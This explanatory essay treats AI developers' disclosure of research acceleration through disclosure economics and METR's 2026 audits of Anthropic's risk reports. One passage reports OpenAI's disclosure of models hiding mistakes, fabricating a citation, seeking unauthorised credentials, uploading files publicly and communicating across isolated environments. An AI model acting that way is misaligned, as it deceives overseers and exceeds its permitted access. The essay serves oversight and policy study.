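| Tracking how much computing power a given test score requires | Possibly extra training runs | Can't separate AI's contribution from other causes |

Surveys are the cheapest way to measure acceleration, but they can miss the tasks that AI has automated most completely. Chan and colleagues point out that once AI has taken over a task, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and no longer report time saved on it.

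Trials are expensive because some researchers have to work without AI. If a company's true speedup factor is t, those researchers lose a share 1 − 1/t of their output. Suppose 50 researchers, who each cost the company $1 million a year, give up AI for two months. The lost work is worth about $1.9 million at a factor of 1.3 and $5 million at 2.5. A trial costs more the more AI speeds up a developer, so reluctance to run one isn't proof of bad faith.

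### Telling unwilling developers from those that can't measure

A regulator could borrow Wagner's distinction between questions about chemicals that are practically unanswerable and those that remain open only because nobody has paid for a routine test. Showing with 95% confidence that a substance causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take about six million rodents, but one or two routine tests can be enough for a first screening.

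AI developers can't determine how their research would have gone without AI. But any large developer can count its researchers, break down its computing power by use, survey its staff and run a small trial. A regulator could require a fixed list of such measurements, presume high risk for developers that skip them, and accept "unknown" as an answer for the acceleration factor itself. An honest developer would then avoid a $400 million obligation for failing to measure a factor that METR couldn't measure either.

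A developer that has struggled to measure its own acceleration should have evidence of its attempts, such as abandoned trials or results it doesn't trust. METR, for example, published its data along with its reasons for doubting them. A regulator should be more suspicious if a company tells customers how much time its coding tools save them but claims it can't estimate the effect on its own staff.

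Some developers collect and publish figures that no law requires, such as Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's figure for the work it delegates to agents. Anthropic has also published a staff survey that asked whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely replace a junior researcher, though METR later found faults in the company's survey methods. Developers evidently think some of these figures are worth collecting.

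Developers that report high acceleration don't contradict the theory, because a high figure currently brings them almost no obligations and may impress investors. Anthropic's statement that it had crossed its own doubling threshold is only slightly better evidence of candour, because crossing the threshold requires so little of it. Nobody knows whether developers would go on measuring if a high result cost them $400 million. Regulators could prepare by recording which measurements each developer makes now. A developer that drops one when the obligation takes effect will find it hard to argue that the measurement was impossible.

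## Why silence does not always give a firm away

A developer that has measured its own acceleration can withhold the result. According to a well-known argument in economics, this should hardly matter, because a regulator could assume the worst of any silent developer and would usually be right.

### How silence unravels

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose five developers have acceleration factors of 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4. Each can prove its factor for free, and none can prove a false one. The regulator knows the five figures but not which developer has which. It imposes $100 million of obligations on each developer per unit of the factor it believes that developer has.

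If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 1.8, for each. The developer at 1.2 can then save $60 million by proving its figure. Once it does, the average of the other four is 1.95, so the developer at 1.5 can save $45 million by doing the same. The average of the remaining three is then 2.1, so the developer at 1.8 also gains by disclosing, and the developer at 2.1 follows. Only the developer at 2.4 has nothing to gain from disclosure, so the regulator can infer its factor from its silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

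If silence always gave a firm away, a legal duty to disclose would be a waste of money. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the assumptions behind this argument. Firms must differ along a single scale, know exactly where they stand on it, and be able to prove it for free. Disclosure must not change how they compete with one another. Everyone in the audience must want the same thing, know the range of firms on the market, and draw the right conclusion from silence. The argument can fail if any one of them is false, and nearly all of them are doubtful for AI developers.

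### When proof is expensive

We can see how much silence each failure allows by assuming that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a developer saves $400 million if the regulator's estimate of its score rises from 0 to 1. Smaller increases save proportionally less.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 what happens when disclosure has a cost, such as giving useful information to competitors. Suppose disclosure costs $40 million, or 0.1 on the safety scale. If every developer below some score x stays silent, the average silent developer has a score of x/2. A developer at x is indifferent when the improvement from x/2 to x is worth exactly the cost:

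x − x/2 = 0.1, which gives x = 0.2.

The bottom fifth of developers stay silent. Their silence is still a bad sign, but the regulator can't tell a developer at 0.19 from one at 0.01. If disclosure costs $100 million, the bottom half stay silent.

Disclosure has a real cost for AI developers because, as CSET notes, how a company uses its models in research may be part of its advantage over rivals. A confidential filing would remove much of this cost. Dranove and Jin cite Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 result that if cost is the only reason for silence, forcing everyone to disclose is wasteful.

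### When the firm may have nothing to disclose

Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, studied an audience that doesn't know whether the firm has the information at all. Suppose that half of developers have no measurement and can't prove that they lack one. The other half know their scores and can prove them for free. The silent group then contains all the uninformed developers, whose average score is 0.5, and the informed ones below x, whose average is x/2. The regulator's estimate of a silent developer's score is

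(½ × ½ + ½x × x/2) / (½ + ½x) = (1 + x²) / (2 + 2x).

An informed developer at x is indifferent when this estimate equals x. That gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so

x = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

Informed developers below 0.41 stay silent, and the regulator treats them as if they were at 0.41. They make up about 29% of the silent group. The regulator can't punish them without also punishing the other 71%, who have nothing to report.

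If u is the share of developers with no measurement, the cutoff below which informed developers can stay silent is √u/(1 + √u). Even a few uninformed developers let informed ones withhold a surprisingly wide range of low scores. When only 1% of developers lack a measurement, informed ones with scores below 0.09 can stay silent. A regulator would gain a lot from knowing which developers have measured their acceleration, even if it never saw the results.

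Both models cover a single piece of news. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that firms receive news repeatedly, so a manager deciding whether to disclose one item must consider what he may learn and want to disclose later. Dranove and Jin similarly note that a safe firm may stay silent because publishing a good result now may oblige it to publish a worse one later. For example, a developer that publishes an automation figure every quarter will attract attention in the quarter it stops.

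### When the audience is too trusting

Unraveling also depends on the audience being suspicious enough. Suppose a share n of the audience takes any silent developer to be average, while the rest reason correctly. Developers below a cutoff of n/(1 + n) then stay silent. If half of the audience is naive, the bottom third of developers stay silent.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game between people who held private information and people who had to act without it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the uninformed players to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many uninformed players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

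Professional regulators ought to be more suspicious than the players were, but they seldom learn what a silent developer was hiding, so they rarely get the feedback that corrected the players. Even professional investors can be inattentive. Dranove and Jin cite a study in which share prices at first reacted 15% less to earnings news released late on a Friday than on other weekdays, and the delayed reaction was 70% larger.

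### When nobody can check the claim

The most serious problem with applying the unraveling argument to acceleration factors is that unraveling requires proof. If the developer with a factor of 2.4 can claim 1.2 as easily as the developer whose factor really is 1.2, the regulator learns nothing from the claim, and no developer has a reason to disclose first.

An outside certificate helps only if the certifier checks carefully. Dranove and Jin describe a 2006 study in which Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman attributed this to TRUSTe issuing seals without much verification.

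A firm can also stay silent to protect its whole industry. Cigarette makers were reluctant to publish evidence of long-term harm, even if their own brand was less harmful, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. Similarly, a developer that proved its factor was a modest 1.8 might alarm a government that had assumed every developer's was 1.2.

### Salad dressing and health plans

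A study of salad dressing by Alan Mathios (2000) tests the theory in nearly ideal conditions, since fat content is easy to measure and print on a label. Dranove and Jin report that many producers of higher-fat dressings left it off until American law required it. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat, so shoppers who treated them all as equally bad would have been wrong about many. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost significant sales, which suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst about them.

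Health insurance is closer to AI because the firms are large and quality is hard to define. Ginger Jin (2005) studied American health maintenance organisations, insurers that provide care through their own networks of doctors. Only about half voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national accreditation body. Some insurers collected and submitted their scores but then told the body not to publish them under their names, so cost wasn't the main reason for staying silent.

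Jin found that plans that disclosed early tended to be in highly competitive markets, but the overall disclosure rate in those markets was lower. This fits with plans wanting to differ from their rivals, since a plan may do better by competing on something else when another already advertises its high quality. A later study by Jin and Alan Sorensen found that plans that allowed publication were better on average than plans that refused it, but the two groups overlapped. A regulator that punished silence there would often have punished plans that were better than some that published.

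### Two audiences that want opposite things

A high acceleration factor may alarm a regulator but please investors. When a developer stays silent, neither audience can assume the figure is one it would dislike, because the developer might be hiding a high figure from the regulator or a low one from investors.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, work out when two audiences can both believe a public claim that nobody can check. Such a claim can be credible if every type of firm does at least as well, adding together its payoffs from the two audiences, when both believe the truth about it as when both believe the opposite. A firm that would lie to one audience in private can therefore still be credible in public, provided that the lie would lose it at least as much with the other audience.

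Suppose the regulator in the standard example conducts no audits and imposes the $400 million obligation on any developer it believes is fast. If the regulator believes the truth, a slow developer saves $400 million and a fast one loses $400 million. If investors believe the truth, the slow developer loses and the fast one gains, by amounts that depend on what the developer could do with the extra investment.

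| What investors' belief in a fast developer is worth | Slow developer's gain from truth | Fast developer's gain from truth | Can a public report be credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million if slow, $500 million if fast | 400 − 250 = $150 million | −400 + 500 = $100 million | Yes |
| $300 million to either type | 400 − 300 = $100 million | −400 + 300 = −$100 million | No, both claim to be slow |
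| $500 million to either type | 400 − 500 = −$100 million | −400 + 500 = $100 million | No, both claim to be fast |

In the top row, both audiences can believe the developer in public, though neither could in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. The other rows show that it can fail even when the audiences want opposite things. Investors' confidence must also be worth more to a fast developer than to a slow one, with the $400 million obligation between the two values. That could happen if a fast developer has AI researchers ready to use any chips it can buy, while a slow one would have to hire people first. But nobody has measured these values, so a regulator's obligation would fall between them only by luck.

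Lawsuits can also keep a developer honest. A slow developer will tell investors the truth, even in private, if shareholders would sue it for claiming to be fast and win more in damages than it gained from the claim. The regulator can learn from the same statement if a fast developer cares more about investors than about the obligation. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

A second audience can also prevent honest reporting. Suppose the regulator offers fast developers help against theft instead of imposing an obligation on them. If the regulator knows the truth, a fast developer gains $50 million, and a slow one gains $20 million by avoiding pointless meetings. Both would report honestly in private. If investors were listening, the slow developer would claim to be fast, giving up $20 million to gain $250 million, and the regulator could no longer believe either developer.

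This matters when a government chooses between confidential filings, which ARI wants, and published figures, which IFP wants. Confidentiality suits a regulator that mainly offers help or wants information for its own planning. If a high report brings a burdensome obligation, publication might discourage underreporting, because a developer that told the regulator it was progressing slowly would also have to tell its investors.

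Farrell and Gibbons discuss an example from tax law. In the 1970s, American firms could choose between two methods of valuing their inventory. Because inflation was high, one method gave lower profits and so lower taxes, but many firms were slow to adopt it. One explanation is that they didn't want the stock market to see lower profits, since American tax law requires firms that use this method for their taxes to use it in their reports to shareholders as well. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to explain any difference between the speed they report to it and the speed they describe to investors.

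### Why a developer might prefer to stay vague

The developer may not want to make a public report even when it would be credible. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If he says nothing, both may stay in the hope of getting it, whereas one leaves if he tells the truth.

A developer in the top row of the table could be in the same position. Suppose the regulator imposes no obligation without a report, because a 30% chance of a high factor isn't enough to justify one. Suppose also that optimistic investors treat a silent developer as fast. Both types then keep quiet, because a slow developer gains $250 million from investors by staying silent and nothing by telling the truth, while a fast developer gains $500 million by staying silent and $100 million by telling the truth.

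The regulator can change this by imposing the obligation on any developer that doesn't report. A slow developer that stays silent would then gain $250 million from investors but pay $400 million, so it would rather tell the truth.

How a developer raises money can also reveal its type. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) models a firm whose financing contract is visible both to investors and to another party, such as a rival, whose reaction affects the firm's profits. It finds that the reasonable outcomes are those that give the firm the highest expected profits before it learns its own type. If the second party is a regulator, revealing the type costs an average of 0.3 × $400 million = $120 million. Hiding it costs nothing if the regulator leaves developers of unknown type alone, and $400 million if the regulator treats them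 as fast. By this logic, outsiders would learn little from developers' financing under a lenient regulator and much more under a strict one.

### What AI developers have chosen to disclose

Anthropic has published the most about research automation. In September 2026, it said that Claude leads 26% of its research and is involved in some way in 90% of its research and development. Scripps News reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering inside the company at any given time, and that 6% to 12% of its computing power, depending on the task, went to safety monitoring. OpenAI and Google have published the figures compared earlier, while Meta and xAI don't appear to have published anything similar.

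Meta and xAI may be silent because they have not measured their acceleration, do not want rivals to know it, or have a figure too low to impress anyone. Their silence is therefore not enough to conclude that they are hiding rapid acceleration. What silence indicates depends on which audience developers care about most. Suppose that 30% of developers are fast, and that fast developers publish 60% of the time and slow ones 20%, because investors like speed. A silent developer then has only an 18% chance of being fast. If an expensive obligation reversed those publication rates, the chance would be 46%.

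At present the first case seems more likely, because a high figure does a developer so little harm. CSET suggests that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment, and notes that they often have little reason to spend much on collecting the figures. Anthropic's explanation is that models which speed up their own development could become harder to understand and control, so they deserve more scrutiny. Both motives could be real, and either would lead a developer to publish.

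OpenAI's disclosures that month are harder to explain as advertising. According to Scripps News, the company revealed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models had acted in surprising or worrying ways. The models hid mistakes, made up a citation, looked for credentials they weren't authorised to have, uploaded files to the public internet, and communicated between environments that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI also published a framework for tracking and reporting such incidents, and described the effort as voluntary because the industry has no common standard.

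Unraveling may help explain why OpenAI disclosed six incidents. After the Hugging Face attack in July, nobody could believe that it had none to report, so silence would have protected it less than before. But the company still chose which incidents to describe. Outsiders don't know how many others it found or how hard it looked, and a developer with better monitoring will find more. A rival that stays silent therefore can't be assumed to be safer than OpenAI, and a rule that treated it as safer would encourage developers to stop looking for incidents.

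Broader measures suggest that voluntary openness isn't steadily improving. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models and how they build them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, though part of the fall may be because the researchers changed some questions and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Several leading developers scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to lead. The index doesn't measure research automation, but if companies with such different scores can coexist, customers and investors evidently don't punish silence very hard.

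### What a duty to disclose would add

A developer that says nothing hasn't made a false statement, so penalties for false reports don't apply. If the law requires an answer, the developer must either give a figure or state that it has none. Auditors and employees can contradict either answer. A standard form would also stop each developer from picking its most flattering measure.

Disclosure can change behaviour as well as inform people. A study cited by Dranove and Jin found that larger water suppliers in Massachusetts that had to mail reports on contaminants to their customers reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. Dranove and Jin also cite a well-known finding that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades, but it didn't hold up when Daniel Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2019 with better data.

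Firms may also improve only what they have to report. When the American government began publishing some of the quality data it collected on nursing homes, the published measures did not improve significantly and the unpublished ones got worse. An AI developer that had to report how often people review AI-written code could increase the number of reviews and make each one shorter.

A mandate could reduce what a government learns. At CSET's workshop, some people with government experience spoke well of AI companies' willingness to share information informally. Strict requirements might lead companies to put their lawyers in charge of what they share, and the required figures could soon be out of date. CSET suggests two tiers of reporting, with detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public. It also notes that informal requests and invited testimony can supplement legal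 duties.

A duty to disclose would help most with figures that someone can check, such as how a developer divides its computing power or the gap between its internal and public models. It would help much less with the acceleration factor, because a developer that now stays silent about a true factor of 2.5 could report 1.3 instead. The regulator would again depend on auditors and employees to contradict the developer.

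## What METR found when it checked Anthropic's reports in 2026

METR has already contradicted a developer in this way. In 2026 it reviewed what two Anthropic risk reports said about automated research, then spent 11 weeks using internal data to estimate the company's acceleration. No law required these checks, and METR did them at Anthropic's invitation. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and credits to use them (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

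### The staff survey behind the February report

Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

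METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults in this survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have picked it, so even 16 such answers couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage.

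METR thought the survey's wording could also lead employees to understate what the model could do. The survey opened by telling staff that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling a stricter safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more alarming answer. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, but didn't ask the people whose answers implied less risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up on only one kind of answer biases the result. If four people misread the question, two in each direction, following up on only the alarming answers corrects two mistakes and leaves the two that understate the risk.

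Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and the company counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning. A model could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating research, for example by running every experiment while people set the research direction. Anthropic's question about replacing a junior researcher could miss this acceleration, which a regulator would want to know about.

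Despite these faults, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in the fields that mattered, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. A regulator should therefore ask an auditor whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion as well as whether the conclusion is right, because the second question alone would not have revealed these faults.

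METR received the confidential material on March 6 and sent Anthropic the finished review on April 27. It wrote two versions of the review, one assessing the report as it stood and one allowing for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions. By then the company had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the report nor the review covered.

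### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic published its next risk report, which was 186 pages long, on August 14. In it, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2 that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026)). In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but didn't believe the work was yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

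METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in it that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

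METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL).

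Whether this counts as shading depends on what Anthropic was supposed to report. Its best estimate was below 2, and it told the public the factor was below 2. But it didn't tell readers how close the estimate was to 2 or how unsure the company was. Suppose the estimate was 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3. There would then be a 46% chance that the true factor exceeded 2, which few readers would guess from "not yet by a factor of 2".

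A yes-or-no threshold encourages this kind of answer, because developers at 1.3 and 1.97 can both truthfully report that they are below 2. A regulator would learn more by requiring a central estimate, a range, and the developer's probability that it has crossed the threshold.

METR found the problem by comparing what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published, without needing a better estimate than Anthropic's. This takes an auditor fairly little work, but it requires the right to see the private document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review too, but redacted nothing.

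Anthropic published more figures before METR finished. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. "Less than 2" in August and "at least 1.5" in September are both consistent with a factor of 1.97, but either could lead readers to think the company was moving more slowly.

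### Eleven weeks with the company's data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, was much more extensive. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, years of data on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI did autonomously. It also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic employees helped throughout, and METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring its acceleration.

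Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

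The interval accounts for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the other assumptions behind the estimate. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

| Basis | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
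| METR's alternative assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them |
| Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, the 1.7 and 1.9 figures differ because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that hard to believe, and they may also help explain why Epoch's own benchmarking showed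 no recent speedup as of August.

The employees' figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. It was about twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated it as very weak evidence, partly because a company whose researchers work faster still has to wait for training runs to finish.

Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate productivity from public figures instead (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output wouldn't necessarily double the company's rate of progress.

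### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that training compute wasn't growing faster than before, so training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR thought causes other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025, but it subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share, and Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

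The 80% makes a large difference to the acceleration factor. METR's 1.9 compares the company's current pace with its earlier pace, whereas the factor in the standard example compares the current pace with the pace without AI help. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18, and AI multiplied that by 1.9/1.18 ≈ 1.6. The full effect of AI is probably somewhat larger, since Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in the earlier period.

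A regulator that received a figure of 1.9 from one developer and 1.6 from another might conclude that the first was moving faster, but the same company could produce both figures by using different comparisons. Any reporting rule would have to specify which comparison to use.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, but research also involves harder judgements, such as which experiment to try next. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. On the other hand, METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

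### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

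Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing, which they usually wouldn't know when a firm stays silent, but they couldn't check how METR had weighed it. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

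Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to tell exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

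McCandlish's argument is a reasonable objection to publication. If a particular training method had doubled a company's pace, describing it could help every rival do the same. But the objection doesn't apply to a regulator that can keep secrets. A government could require the auditor to send it the full report and let the developer redact only the public version. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full METR report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

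A developer's right to redact can weaken deterrence even when the auditor is free to state its conclusion. If the regulator can't impose a penalty without proof that the developer can withhold, the auditor's finding deters no better than one that a dependent auditor suppresses.

### Whether Anthropic had reached its doubling threshold

In August Anthropic said publicly that the threshold had "not yet" been crossed. METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed it. In November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed it already.

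The 1.9 estimate alone doesn't settle the question. If we treat the confidence interval as a probability distribution, there is only about a 40% chance that the pace had more than doubled. The policy also requires progress to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and on METR's central figures it was about 1.6 times that. If the pace had actually tripled and AI still caused 80% of the increase, the ratio would be 3/1.4, or about 2.1.

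But Anthropic's policy also counts a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet observed. METR saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration, and Anthropic's staff described early signs that AI could soon make important contributions to training models on its own. By November the company had answered yes in its statement to the US securities regulator. It's unclear whether it should have done so in August. METR, which read the private report and saw some internal forecasts, said only that it plausibly should have, and the public can't see that evidence.

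### Shading or honest uncertainty

Most of the mistakes METR found made the risk look lower. The survey's answer options, its wording, the selective follow-up and the miscounted response all made the model look less capable, and the public August report made the acceleration look smaller. If the errors were random, some should have made the risk look greater. But METR was reviewing arguments that the risk was low, so it was mainly looking for reasons the risk might be higher. Such a review would produce one-sided criticism even if a company's errors went both ways.

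The incentives don't clearly favour understating the figure either. Crossing the threshold would have added little to Anthropic's obligations, and California's fine for false statements, at most $1 million per violation, was tiny for a company its size. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly. A model based only on these incentives would predict little understatement and perhaps some exaggeration. Anthropic may have had other reasons to prefer a lower figure, such as avoiding public alarm, but METR's findings don't show that it acted on them.

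There was a lot of genuine uncertainty. The private report said its central estimate was probably too high, but that a factor above 2 was still plausible. METR's staff disagreed with one another after 11 weeks with the data. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it isn't surprising that people at Anthropic found the evidence hard to interpret.

Timing explains some of the difference between the August and November figures. Two of the unreleased models in METR's analysis finished training after July 15, the date METR's review uses for the models in the August report. The 1.9 estimate therefore can't prove that Anthropic's August statement was wrong. The private version of the August report is much better evidence, because it records what Anthropic believed when it wrote the public version.

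Confidentiality explains the missing sentence less well. Details of training methods could help a rival, but saying that a factor above 2 was plausible wouldn't show anyone how to achieve it. METR published its own estimate of about 2 in November, so by then Anthropic evidently didn't think a figure of that size was too sensitive to release, though it might have judged the risk differently in August.

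At most, the evidence supports the claim that Anthropic chose the more reassuring of two defensible descriptions. German banks seem to have done something similar with the discretion in their risk models. A penalty for knowingly false statements would probably not have applied, since Anthropic's public statement agreed with its central estimate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing a lot in August, some of it alarming.

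### What an unwilling developer could hide

METR's assessment gives a rough idea of how precise an audit can be when a developer cooperates. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3. If there was an 80% chance that the truth lay between those figures, the standard deviation of its estimate was about 0.66. In the standard example, if an auditor this precise wrongly judged 5% of developers that truthfully reported 1.3 to be lying, it would catch a developer that reported 1.3 when its true speedup was 2.5 about 57% of the time. The regulator would then have to audit about 35% of "low" reports to deter lying.

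The same auditor would rarely detect underreporting near a threshold. If it accepted a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer whose true value was 1.97, it would have only about a 7% chance of catching a developer that reported 1.97 when its true value was 2.1. Most of the evidence would have to come from private estimates and internal forecasts.

Anthropic gave METR that kind of material voluntarily, so METR's findings can't show how accurately other developers report. A company that invites an auditor may have less to hide than one that doesn't, or may expect a high figure to harm it less. A developer that faced a $400 million obligation could refuse the interviews, withhold its forecasts and keep its best-informed researchers away from the auditor. If that raised the standard deviation from 0.66 to above about 1.5, even auditing every "low" report would no longer deter lying.
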